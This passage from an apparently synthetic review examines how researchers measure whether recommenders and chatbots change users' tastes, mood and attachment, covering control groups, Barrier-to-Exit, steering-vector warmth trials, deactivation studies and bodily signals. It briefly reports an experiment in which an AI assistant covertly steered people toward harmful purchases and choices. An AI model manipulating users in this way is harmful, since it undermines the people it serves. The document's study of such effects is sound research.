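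The trailers reduce the role of information but don't remove it. After a month of watching documentaries, a man may have learned that they are funnier than he expected. The distinction between gaining this information and changing taste is partly a matter of definition, because finding out what you enjoy is a normal way to develop tastes.

The control group is essential because choices that only reveal preferences can appear to change them. Since the 1950s, psychologists have found that people rate an item more highly after choosing it over a similar one. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed in *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010) that this can happen even if preferences never change. Suppose a woman rates two films at 6 out of 10 and then picks one. Ratings contain random error, so her choice is evidence that she already liked that film slightly more, and her next rating of it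 will tend to be higher. An analyst who sees users rate documentaries more highly after clicking on them could easily mistake this for influence.

In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues tested whether misleading people about their own choices would change their preferences. Participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes led them to believe that they had picked the other one. When the participants saw the same pairs again, they chose the face they had originally rejected more often than they otherwise would have. Their earlier tastes can't explain this, because the researchers decided which choices to swap. A recommender that labels someone a documentary fan might have a similar effect, although judging faces is very different from choosing films.

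### Choices after the AI is removed

Researchers can also remove the recommender. If everyone gets a plain alphabetical list for a few weeks and the two groups immediately start choosing alike, the recommender had probably changed only which options people saw. If its former users still watch more documentaries, the cause could be information, habit or taste.

Changing the setting helps to separate habit from taste. In *The Pull of the Past* (2011), David Neal, Wendy Wood and colleagues gave cinema-goers either fresh or week-old popcorn. People who usually ate popcorn at the cinema ate about as much of the stale popcorn as of the fresh, although they didn't like it. In a meeting room, they ate less of the stale popcorn. A researcher could ask the man to pick a film from a printed list for an evening with friends. If he picks a thriller there but plays documentaries at home, habit is the more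 likely reason for the documentaries, unless he picked the thriller to suit his friends.

A longer study came closer to measuring taste directly. In a 12-week study, Lorenzo Porcaro, Emilia Gómez and Carlos Castillo gave 110 people daily recommendations of electronic music, a genre most of them didn't know or like (*Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, 2024). They measured listening and attitudes to the genre, and found that varied recommendations could make people more open to it. The study compared more varied recommendations with less varied ones, so it is better evidence about variety than about recommenders in general.

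### AI advice on purchases and personal decisions

Experiments with chatbots have mostly measured choices. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sahand Sabour and colleagues had 233 people discuss purchases or personal problems with an AI assistant. On purchases, 62 per cent of those whom the assistant covertly steered moved towards a harmful option, compared with 36 per cent of those with a neutral assistant. On personal problems, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

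The Google DeepMind experiments described earlier, in which Gemini made many people switch investment funds or health supplements, also recorded a choice soon after a conversation. Neither study shows a change in preferences. A man who switches sleeping tablets because a chatbot called the new one safer still wants a good night's sleep without side effects. The chatbot has changed his belief about which tablet provides it.

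One possible test is to give everyone accurate information about the products after the conversation and let them choose again. If the groups then choose alike, the AI had changed beliefs. A remaining difference could be a change of taste, but it could also mean that people didn't believe the correction or didn't want to seem inconsistent.

### Preferences about preferences

A test that detects a change of taste doesn't show whether the person minds the change. Franklin and colleagues note that the industry has largely replaced recommenders that use people's ratings with systems that learn from behaviour, which predict behaviour better. Companies therefore collect little evidence about whether people mind. A man who watches reality shows every night and wishes he didn't can have the same viewing logs as one who is happy to watch them.

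Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that researchers can separate welcome preference changes from unwelcome ones only by asking about *meta-preferences*, which are preferences about one's own preferences. If someone enjoys a film but wishes he didn't, they call it a guilty pleasure. Conversely, one of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recipe app that gave him a taste for mushrooms would help him, but one that gave a committed vegetarian a taste for bacon would not help the vegetarian.

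People also care about how their tastes change. Someone may be glad to come to love opera by going to performances, but object if an app quietly brings about the same change. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could ask before showing something likely to change a user's preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show the preferences it has inferred, such as a liking for 1970s musicals, and let the user reject them.

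Researchers should ask about meta-preferences before people use the system, because someone who has come to love reality shows may also have come to approve of loving them. Ashton and Franklin accept that a recommender could change a person's meta-preferences and then satisfy the new ones. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but say nobody knows how easily a recommender could shift them.

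The answers are also self-reports, and many people would like to be the sort of person who wants to watch documentaries. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong liking. A man who vaguely feels he ought to watch fewer thrillers may not want a recommender to act on that feeling.

### Barrier-to-Exit

The tests described so far need willing participants, but *Barrier-to-Exit*, a measure Bogdana Rakova and Rumman Chowdhury proposed in 2019, needs only a log of ratings. It is meant to capture how much effort a user must make to show a recommender that her preferences have changed. *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) applied it to Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018.

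The calculation starts with a preference score for each category of book in each period:

score = sum of (relevance of each book to the category × its star rating)

Suppose a reader gives five stars to a thriller with a relevance to the thriller category of 1, and four stars to a horror novel with a relevance of 0.5. Her thriller score is (5 × 1) + (4 × 0.5) = 7. Rystrøm had no relevance figures, so he estimated them from how often Amazon's category labels appeared together.

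The next step is to set limits two standard deviations above and below the reader's recent average. Her preference counts as changed when her score goes from above the upper limit to below the lower one. Her Barrier-to-Exit is the sum of her scores in between. If the limits stay at 12 and 3 (in practice they move) and her scores are 13, 9, 7, 5 and 2, the barrier is 9 + 7 + 5 = 21. Another reader with scores of 13, 5 and 2 has a barrier of 5, supposedly because she found it easier to leave.

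In a study of more than 50,000 users, Rystrøm found that the barrier grew by about 1.8 per cent a year, or 43 per cent over two decades. He concludes that changing preferences became harder for these users, but says his results are not a "smoking gun" for manipulation.

His main reservation is sampling bias. He kept only people with more than 20 ratings, and Barrier-to-Exit is defined only for those whose scores crossed from one limit to the other. That left well under 1 per cent of the users in the dataset, most of them very active. The definition also excludes the people who matter most, because if a recommender kept a reader in thrillers so effectively that she never left, she would have no Barrier-to-Exit value.

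The score is a doubtful measure of preference. Every rating adds to it, even a bad one, so a reader who gives one star to each of five thrillers scores the same as a reader who gives five stars to a single thriller. The barrier therefore depends heavily on how many books people rate. Rystrøm adjusts for this. In his model, doubling the number of ratings is associated with a barrier about 53 per cent higher, a bigger difference than the whole 20-year trend.

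The data also do not show what Amazon recommended. Its recommendations were probably based mostly on browsing and purchases, whereas ratings are public advice to other customers. The data include no comparison group of readers without a recommender. Amazon's customers and catalogue also changed enormously between 1998 and 2018, and either change could have raised the barrier.

### Simulated changes of taste

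Some researchers study preference change with mathematical models in which a recommender and its users affect each other. A simple model represents a man's taste as a number between 0 (only thrillers) and 1 (only documentaries) and updates it after each recommendation:

new taste = old taste + a × (recommended film − old taste)

The number a sets how strongly recommendations attract him. If he starts at 0.5 and the recommender offers only documentaries, which count as 1, his taste reaches 0.83 after ten recommendations when a is 0.1, but only 0.55 when a is 0.01. If a is zero, his taste doesn't change, and if a is negative, because he gets bored with documentaries, it moves towards thrillers.

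*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath, 2025) analyses a more elaborate model of this kind. The recommender learns from users' feedback as if their tastes were fixed, but their tastes drift towards whatever it recommends. The long-run result depends on how the recommender balances *exploitation* (offering what has worked so far) against *exploration* (trying something else). Heavy exploitation can push users' tastes apart and produce a *filter bubble*, in which people see an ever narrower range of content.

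These results show what would happen if people behaved as they do in the model. They aren't evidence that real users' tastes have shifted, because the researchers assumed the drift towards recommendations. Sarah Dean and Jamie Morgenstern, whose work Lankireddy and colleagues cite, instead assume that people move towards recommendations they already agree with and reject the rest.

Real data can contradict a plausible model. Rystrøm cites a 2014 study of the film site MovieLens, which found that the content users saw became slightly less varied over time, but that it narrowed less for those who followed the recommendations. Those users may already have differed from the others, so the study doesn't show that recommendations broaden people's tastes.

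Researchers can instead estimate the rule by which tastes change from users' data. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), by Micah Carroll and colleagues, describes a method that predicts how users' preferences would develop under different recommenders, then penalises a recommender for causing unwanted shifts. The researchers tested it on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. With real users, the method would have to infer preferences from clicks, so it would face the identification problem described earlier.

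Ashton and Franklin also object to the baseline used by Carroll and colleagues, who treat a shift as natural if it would have happened with random recommendations. Under this definition, someone who uses a recommender to develop a taste for documentaries would count as having been shifted unnaturally.

Researchers can still use a model to design a useful experiment. A film service could randomly vary how often its recommender suggests unfamiliar films, then offer all users the same fixed menu. If seeing few unfamiliar films narrows tastes, users who were shown fewer of them should choose from fewer genres, even without the recommender.

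### Auditing a recommender's response to its users

*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proposes measures based on "what if" questions. An auditor has to specify what to change, which outcome to observe, and how to turn that outcome into a number. Counting how many genres appear on a home screen doesn't qualify, because the auditor hasn't changed anything.

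Two of their measures concern users' control over their recommendations. *Reachability* is how much a user can, by changing her own ratings, raise the chance that a particular film is recommended to her. Suppose a user who has rated only thrillers has a 1 per cent chance of being recommended a certain documentary. If the best possible set of new ratings would raise that chance to 20 per cent, she has some power to get recommendations other than thrillers, but she has very little if it would rise only to 2 per cent. *Stability* is how little a user's recommendations change when other people alter their ratings, for instance to promote a product.

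Sharma and colleagues compared two common types of recommender. One used matrix factorisation, which predicts ratings from patterns shared by users and films, and the other used a neural network that considers the order of a user's ratings. With matrix factorisation, users could more easily change their own recommendations (better reachability), but other people could also more easily interfere with them (lower stability).

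Reachability addresses much the same question as Barrier-to-Exit, but an auditor can calculate it without waiting for people to change their habits, even for someone who watches only thrillers. The auditor needs access to the recommender, or at least the ability to give it ratings and see what it recommends. But reachability describes how the recommender responds to a user, whose taste may be the same whether a documentary is easy or almost impossible to reach. To measure an effect on taste, the auditor would have to change the recommendations and observe what people later choose from a menu that the recommender doesn't control.

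## Trials lasting weeks that track mood and attachment

Researchers can check whether someone's taste in films has changed by offering them the same choice of films twice. They have no similar set of choices for measuring mood, so they mostly have to ask people how they feel, and the answer depends on the period the question covers.

### How researchers measure mood

| Instrument | What people answer | Period covered |
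|---|---|---|
| Affect grid | Mark one square to show how pleasant and how energetic they feel | This moment |
| PANAS | Rate 20 adjectives, such as "excited" and "upset", from 1 to 5 | Set by the instructions, from "right now" to "in general" |
| Experience sampling | A few short questions on a phone or computer, once or several times a day | The moment or the day, repeated for days or weeks |
| PHQ-2 and GAD-2 | How often they have had two symptoms of depression or of anxiety | Past two weeks |
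| WHO-5 | How often they have felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested | Past two weeks |
| UCLA loneliness scale | How often they feel left out, isolated and so on | Usually none stated |

Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister, tells a chatbot about it and then marks the affect grid. She may feel better because telling someone was a relief, because the chatbot was new and amusing, or because 20 minutes had passed. In each case, the improvement could wear off by the evening. The PHQ-2, a clinical scale, by contrast covers the past fortnight, so 20 minutes of conversation should hardly change her answer. If it does, her present mood has probably affected her memory of the fortnight.

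Repeated prompts come closer to measuring a lasting state. If a single rating has a reliability of r as a measure of how someone usually feels, the average of k ratings has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

provided that the passing influences on each rating are unrelated. With r at 0.5, the average of 11 daily ratings has a reliability of about 0.92.

### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

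Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, varied how hard a chatbot tried to befriend people. They used a *steering vector*, a list of numbers added to the values that a language model computes internally while it produces text:

steered values = original values + λ × steering vector

The multiplier λ controlled how relationship-seeking the model, Llama-3.1-70B, was. At −1 it was cold and formal, at 0 it behaved as usual, and at +1 it joked, claimed feelings and talked about itself. Steering the model this way was harder for users to override than written instructions such as "be friendly". In simulated conversations where the user asked for a different manner, models with written instructions shifted by about 4 points on a 10-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model shifted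 by less than 0.25.

In the main trial, 1,996 British adults talked to one of five versions of a model (λ at −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1) for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Participants were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal matters or UK policy, and to use a model that either did or did not remember earlier conversations. They rated the model after every session and their attachment to it every Friday. They answered clinical and loneliness questionnaires before and after the month.

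The table compares the warm versions (λ above 0) with the cold ones (λ below 0). Differences are on 100-point scales unless marked SD (standard deviations).

| Measure | Warm minus cold | Change over the month |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 | Gap shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, not significant | Gap stayed about the same |
| Pleasantness of mood after a session | +2.5 | Declined with warm versions |
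| Feeling understood by it | +10.3 | Declined, faster with warm versions |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 | Rose, faster with warm versions |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 | Compared at start and end only |
| Emotional health | 0.00 SD | Compared at start and end only |
| Social health | +0.04 SD, not significant | Compared at start and end only |

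Enjoyment and attachment changed differently over the weeks. People found the warm versions less engaging and the cold ones more engaging, but they became sadder about the conversations ending, especially with the warm versions. They wanted more AI companionship but showed no detectable gain in health. A single-session test would have shown an 11-point advantage for warmth, nearly three times the advantage that remained by the twentieth session.

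Engagement and attachment peaked when the model's warmth was set to around λ = 0.5 and were lower at λ = 1. The researchers estimate that the typical model released in 2025 behaved like their model at about λ = 0.28.

The evidence that attachment grew is weaker than the evidence that enjoyment faded. Sadness was measured with one question about the conversations being finished "this week", and most of the rise came in the last week, when they were finishing for good. Participants may have been sadder because the conversations were ending permanently rather than because they had become more attached. This doesn't explain why sadness rose faster with the warm versions, but that difference was only just statistically significant.

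Kirk and colleagues also measured attachment through behaviour. At the end of the trial, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the AI or leave immediately. Pay was fixed, so those who said goodbye spent extra time without earning more. About 44 per cent said goodbye, and they had reported much more sadness than those who left (66 against 36 points). In a separate trial where people had only one main conversation, the odds of a goodbye were about half as high, which implies a rate of about 28 per cent. Politeness could therefore explain more than half of the goodbyes, although participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

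Overall, goodbyes didn't distinguish the warm versions of the AI from the cold ones, because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. About 16 per cent of that group felt more negative towards the AI afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 per cent for the other versions. Saying goodbye seems to have meant different things to different people.

The researchers then sorted participants by the direction of their trends. For 23 per cent, enjoyment fell while sadness rose, which they call a signal of dependency forming. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, an increase of about 4 percentage points. This classification treats a tiny fall in enjoyment the same as a steep one, and each person's sadness trend rests on at most four ratings, including the doubtful last one. Like the change scores described earlier, it is better evidence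 about groups than about any one person.

People who discussed personal matters ended the month with slightly lower emotional health than people who discussed policy (by 0.06 standard deviations). But they were no worse off than participants in the single-conversation trial, while the policy group was better off. Kirk and colleagues therefore think the personal conversations more likely failed to help than did harm.

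### Advice that people say they followed

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 British adults. Most had a single 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o about their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of the advice group said they had followed its advice.

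In the control group, where the chatbot gave advice about hobbies, 59.5 per cent also said they had followed it. The 16-point difference is a better guide to what personal advice added than the 75.6 per cent. Both figures are unverified self-reports, so a participant who remembers being told to exercise may count walks she would have taken anyway. A demand effect is also possible, as Luettgau and colleagues acknowledge.

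The researchers combined ten questionnaires into one well-being score. Right after the conversation, the advice group scored 0.09 lower than the control group, relative to where each had started. By the follow-up, the gap was 0.02 (95 per cent interval from 0.07 lower to 0.04 higher), so talking about personal problems had no lasting advantage over talking about hobbies.

The paper's summary describes the first gap as a temporary loss of well-being caused by the advice. But the researchers also found that chatting about hobbies briefly improved well-being, so the gap may partly come from the control group feeling better. The combined score also makes the short-term result harder to interpret, because it mixes the affect grid, which covers the present moment, with the PHQ and WHO-5, which cover the past two weeks.

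People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who hadn't, by 0.11 at the follow-up. The difference was at least as large in the control group (0.17), where the advice was about hobbies, so this isn't good evidence that the advice itself helped. Acting on almost any suggestion may be good for people, or those who were already prepared to change their lives may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

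Averages can hide individual harm, so the researchers also counted people whose depression or anxiety scores rose from below 3 to 3 or more, and people whose scores rose by at least 2 points. A score of 3 is the usual threshold for concern on these six-point scales. About 6 to 8 per cent got worse by these measures, with similar rates in every group. Without a control group, the chatbot could have been blamed for these cases.

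### Closeness over five days

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people bond more strongly with an AI that has more information about them. For five days, 992 people talked with an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. The model received summaries of earlier conversations in one group, a profile based on a long questionnaire in another, and neither in a third.

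In the five-day trial, people in all three groups felt closer to the model each day, and personalisation made no significant difference. Kirk and colleagues likewise found that memory had little effect on attachment. However, everyone in the five-day trial used an AI, so the trial can't separate the effect of using one from the effect of answering the same questions five times. The analysis also excluded the roughly 10 per cent of people who dropped out, which could have exaggerated the rise.

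Five days may also be too short to show how such a bond develops. In Kirk and colleagues' four-week trial, the feeling of being understood declined over time. The two trials used different models and questions, so their results don't contradict each other, but a researcher who stopped after a week could easily mistake an early rise for a lasting trend.

The trial compared a self-report with a record of behaviour, though it did not report a mood scale. People whose model remembered past conversations did not describe their conversations as more intimate than the other groups did. But the researchers' count of pieces of personal information in their messages grew faster from day to day than in the other groups. These participants were apparently telling the model more without noticing.

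### An earlier trial and its heavy users

The best-known trial of this kind is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for four weeks, and randomly varied whether it used text or one of two voices and whether the conversations were personal. In the first version of the paper, in March 2025, they reported that voice had some benefits for loneliness, which faded with heavy use, but in a later revision they reported no significant effects of the assigned conditions.

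The MIT trial's remaining finding was a correlation between choosing to use the chatbot more and having worse outcomes, including more loneliness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) also links sustained AI companionship to lower well-being, through less contact with other people. But the MIT trial didn't randomly assign people to heavy use, and lonely people have more reason to talk to a chatbot. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Later experiments with larger samples, or with people who stop using AI, are better evidence about cause.

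### Facebook and Instagram as a yardstick

An effect of 0.05 standard deviations is hard to interpret without a comparison, such as the effect of leaving social media. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and colleagues paid people to leave either Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 US election. The treatment group stayed away for six weeks and the control group for only the first week. Leaving Facebook improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.041.

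These effects are small and hard to detect. With an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, a randomly chosen person who left the platform would feel better than a randomly chosen person in the control group about 51.7 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if leaving had no effect. A trial that measured mood once, at the end, would need about 4,400 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect that size. About 1,900 per group would be enough if the trial also measured mood at the start and the two measurements correlated at 0.75. The Facebook and Instagram experiments had more than 35,000 participants between them.

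By this standard, Kirk and colleagues' result for emotional health is informative, because its interval (−0.05 to 0.05) excludes a difference as large as the Facebook effect, though not one as large as the Instagram effect. The comparison with those effects is loose, since the study tested two kinds of chatbot against each other, not a chatbot against no chatbot.

*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied the deactivation method from Facebook studies to AI. It blocked AI assistants in the browsers of 625 American ChatGPT users, for 14 days in the treatment group and one day in the control group. Although most participants used AI mainly for practical tasks, loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the treatment group, which also reported meeting more people in person. Some participants described asking relatives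 or colleagues questions they would otherwise have put to an AI.

The trial found no significant effect on emotional state, but it was too small to rule one out. Two weeks after the block ended, the treatment group's emotional state was 0.076 better, with an approximate 95 per cent interval from −0.07 to 0.22. An effect as large as Facebook's is well within that range. The loneliness estimate may also be too high. The researchers chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.3, and when a small trial finds a significant effect much smaller than it was designed to detect, it has often overestimated that effect.

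At the same follow-up, the treatment group reported less AI use than the control group. Usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference. The records covered only ChatGPT and about half the participants, so a real reduction may have gone unrecorded. But if giving up AI for two weeks made the treatment group want to describe themselves as lighter users, it could also have made them want to report less loneliness.

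### Changes in mood that no AI caused

People often turn to a chatbot when they feel unusually bad, and unusually bad days tend to be followed by better ones, a pattern called *regression to the mean*. If two loneliness scores taken a month apart correlate at 0.7, people who start 1.5 standard deviations above the average will, on average, be 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 above it a month later. They improve by 0.45 standard deviations without any treatment, which is more than seven times the Facebook effect. A company that surveyed lonely new users twice, a month apart, could report this improvement as a success.

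Ordinary life also changes mood. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), a randomised trial of a well-being app called Flourish, students became less lonely over the semester whether or not they had the app, but loneliness fell faster among those who had it. This is one of the more encouraging results for an AI designed to support well-being, rather than a general chatbot.

Asking people about their feelings can change their answers. *Initial Elevation Bias in Subjective Reports* (2018), by Patrick Shrout and colleagues, found that people report more negative feelings the first time they answer a questionnaire than they do later. This makes mood seem to improve in any before-and-after study. A control group that answers equally often corrects for the effect, but Kirk and colleagues' single-conversation group answered far fewer questions than the people who came every weekday, which may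 partly explain why the daily policy group seemed to gain. Repeated questions may also suggest feelings, because someone asked every Friday whether she is sad may start to wonder if she should be.

Dropout is a bigger problem when it differs between groups. In the ChatGPT trial, 85.9 per cent of the treatment group completed the final survey but only 74.3 per cent of the control group did, perhaps because the treatment group could earn an $80 bonus for staying off AI and the control group only $5.71. Suppose that in both groups, loneliness had fallen by 0.5 standard deviations more among people who left than among those who stayed. Losing them would make the control group look 0.13 standard deviations lonelier than it was and the treatment group 0.07 lonelier. Dropout could then account for more than half of the 0.10 effect. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the missing answers and got similar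 results, but such adjustments work only if the answers people did give explain why they left. Kirk and colleagues and Luettgau and colleagues had less dropout, and found no difference between their groups.

The payments are another problem, since $80 might improve some people's mood by itself. The one-day control did make the groups' expectations of the study more similar than if one group had carried on as normal, because everyone agreed to give up AI and did so at least briefly.

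The control activity matters just as much when a trial gives people an AI as when it takes one away. According to the review *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or journaling, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. In another study it covers, daily texting with an AI companion helped less than daily texting with a randomly assigned human peer, although the human pairs had first met briefly in person.

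*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 people to either talk to a companion chatbot or play word games for ten minutes a day over three weeks. The chatbot had no significant effect on participants' social health. But with that sample size, a simple comparison at the end could reliably detect only effects of about 0.4 standard deviations or larger, far larger than any the Facebook experiment found.

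### Why time spent cannot stand in for well-being

Companies already record how long people use a chatbot and how often they return, but the trials give little support for treating these figures as a sign that it does people good. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, the warm versions of the chatbot made people more inclined to seek AI companionship without improving their health. Little can be learned from attendance in that experiment, because participants were paid £12 an hour.

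In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The typical user wanted about $100 to leave, but those who left became slightly happier and more satisfied with their lives. People can use a service heavily and want a lot of money to give it up, yet feel slightly better without it.

Time spent isn't a reliable measure of harm either. In Zhao and colleagues' trial, the fall in loneliness after people gave up ChatGPT was unrelated to how many minutes a day they said they used AI. If time spent were a reliable measure, the heaviest users should have benefited most. Loneliness fell more among people who had held an account for longer, perhaps because AI had replaced more of their habits of asking other people. This difference by account age needs to be replicated, since a trial of 625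 people is small for comparing subgroups.

A usage log gives the same value to an hour of useful help with a tax form and an hour of worrying at three in the morning. Return visits are also ambiguous, because people may come back every night either because the conversations help them or because they never help enough. If a chatbot persuades someone to ring an old friend, that person may use it less because their life has improved. A company that trained the chatbot to maximise hours of use would be training it to avoid that result.

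## Signals from the body and brain

Mood questionnaires depend on people noticing what they feel and being willing to report it. Sensors on the skin, face or head can record a person's reactions throughout a conversation without asking questions. *Ear Thermography as a Candidate Dynamic Index of Sympathetic and Parasympathetic Activity* (2026) describes researchers' hope that bodily signals could provide unbiased, continuous measures of feelings and help predict actions such as purchases. That would require bodily reactions to match feelings closely, but the evidence suggests that they match only loosely.

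### What the sensors record

| Signal | What the sensor records | What it tracks best | Speed | What disturbs it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conductance | How easily a tiny current passes through the skin, which depends on sweat | Arousal | 1 to 3 seconds | Heat, movement, deep breaths |
| Heart rate | Beats per minute | Arousal, physical and mental effort | A few seconds | Movement, posture, caffeine |
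| Heart-rate variability | Differences in the time between beats | Activity of the nerves that calm the body | 20 seconds to several minutes | Breathing, talking, exercise |
| Pupil size | Width of the pupil | Arousal, mental effort, attention | Starts within a second | Changes in light |
| Facial muscle activity | Electrical activity in the muscles for smiling and frowning | Pleasant or unpleasant reactions | Under a second | Talking, polite smiles |
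| EEG (electroencephalography) | Tiny voltages on the scalp, produced by large groups of brain cells | Attention and alertness | Thousandths of a second | Talking, blinking, jaw movements |

*Arousal* here means how activated the body is, from drowsy to highly alert. Sweating, heartbeat and pupil size depend on the autonomic nervous system, which works without conscious control. According to *Attachment-Related Differences in Emotion Regulation in Adults*, its responses mainly reveal how aroused a person is, and reveal much less about whether she is enjoying herself.

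Facial muscles come closer to showing whether a reaction is pleasant than autonomic measures such as heart rate and skin conductance do. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions*, a meta-analysis of experiments in which people tried to calm their own feelings, suggests that muscle measures may also be more robust. One of these is how hard a person blinks at a sudden noise, which increases when they feel bad. But a blink only measures a single moment, while heart rate and skin conductance can track a reaction as it develops.

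Heart-rate variability is the hardest of these signals to interpret. Many researchers treat high variability as a sign of well-being, but *Heart Rate Variability's Association with Positive and Negative Affect in Daily Life*, which recorded people's heartbeats over seven days, linked higher variability to less enthusiasm when people were upright and inactive. Earlier studies disagree about whether high variability accompanies better or worse mood. Exercise temporarily lowers variability but improves mood, so a chatbot that persuaded someone to go for a walk could make her happier while her sensor readings seemed to get worse.

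EEG readings are ambiguous too. Alpha brain waves, around 8 to 13 cycles a second, weaken at the back of the head when someone pays attention to an image. *Relationships between subjective experience, electroencephalogram, and heart rate variability during a series of cosmetic behavior* points out that another rhythm at a similar frequency weakens when people move or imagine moving.

### From a signal to a state of mind

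Suppose a researcher knows that a certain skin-conductance response appears in 70 per cent of a woman's anxious moments. When it appears while she is talking to a chatbot, he concludes that the chatbot has made her anxious. This is *reverse inference*, working backwards from a signal to a state of mind. Its accuracy also depends on how often the response appears when she is calm.

Suppose that it appears in 40 per cent of her calm moments, and that 20 per cent of all her moments are anxious. Out of 100 moments, 20 are anxious, and 14 of those produce the signal. The other 80 are calm, and 32 of those produce it. Only 14 of the 46 signals, about 30 per cent, therefore mark anxiety. Bayes' theorem gives the same answer:

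P(anxious | signal) = P(signal | anxious) × P(anxious) / P(signal) = 0.7 × 0.2 / 0.46 ≈ 0.30

The signal raises the probability of anxiety from 20 to 30 per cent, and the absence of the signal lowers it to 11 per cent. But a company that treated every signal as anxiety would be wrong about 70 per cent of the time. If the signal appeared in only 5 per cent of calm moments, 14 out of 18 signals, or 78 per cent, would mark anxiety.

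*Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* notes that the starting probability depends on what people are doing. If the woman were waiting for medical results and half her moments were anxious, she would be anxious 64 per cent of the times the original signal appeared. A company therefore can't assume that a sensor tested in one setting will be equally accurate in another.

Adding a second sensor helps less than one might expect. If two signals each had the original figures and were otherwise unrelated, seeing both would raise the probability of anxiety to 43 per cent. But heart rate and skin conductance both rise with arousal, so the second signal often adds little to the first.

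Even with random assignment, an experiment can show that a chatbot caused extra signals without showing what they meant. In the original example, the signal appears in 46 per cent of moments. If a chatbot increased the share of anxious moments from 20 to 30 per cent, the signal would appear in 49 per cent. It would also appear in 49 per cent if the chatbot caused no anxiety but made people concentrate harder, so that the signal appeared in 44 per cent of calm moments instead of 40.

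The same applies to brain signals. Pictures of frightened faces reliably activate the amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, but *How to design real-world functional near-infrared spectroscopy studies* explains that learning, surprise and attention activate it too. Some researchers have concluded that all reverse inference is invalid. *When fixing problems kills personal development* calls this conclusion too pessimistic, and the calculation above supports that criticism, because a signal that rarely occurs without a particular state can be good evidence of it.

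### Do emotions have bodily fingerprints?

Reverse inference would be much easier if each emotion produced its own pattern across several signals. Fear, for example, might combine a fast pulse with sweaty palms and quick breathing, while anger produced a different combination. The fingerprint hypothesis is that such patterns exist.

In *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018) tested whether each emotion has a distinct bodily response by pooling 202 laboratory studies, which had 8,443 participants in total. The studies provoked emotions with films, memories, insults and other methods, and measured bodily changes. Skin-conductance responses rose by similar amounts for anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness (0.45 to 0.61 standardised units), compared with 0.15 for neutral material. Heart rate rose by 0.52 for anger, 0.49 for fear and 0.33 for happiness.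 No average change was specific to one emotion.

Reactions also varied widely within each emotion. Real differences between the results, rather than sampling error, accounted for 83 per cent of the variation in how much fear raised heart rate. Siegel and colleagues trained a computer program to recognise emotions from combinations of signals. It identified anger fairly often when anger was present, but it labelled other emotions as anger almost as often. As in the earlier example, a researcher can therefore learn very little from the label "anger".

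Siegel and colleagues prefer another explanation, that the body prepares for whatever a person is about to do. Shouting in anger takes a different amount of energy from sitting in silent anger, so the heart responds differently. This matters for chatbot studies because an angry user usually only types.

Some researchers still think each emotion has its own bodily pattern. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions and manifest in basal physiology* describes theories in which these patterns evolved to help people survive. Researchers who hold this view can also argue that laboratory films are too weak to produce the full pattern. That may be true, but a conversation with a chatbot is often no more intense than a film, so it may not produce the full pattern either.

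Pleasant feelings are especially hard to detect. *Autonomic nervous system activity during positive emotions* (Behnke, Kreibig and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 180 studies with 6,546 participants and found that emotions such as joy, pride and gratitude produced weak and highly variable bodily changes, or none. The paper presents its conclusions as hypotheses for future research because the existing studies have many limitations. For now, the lack of a measured bodily change is poor evidence that someone isn't enjoying a companion chatbot.

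### An empathetic agent and a neutral one

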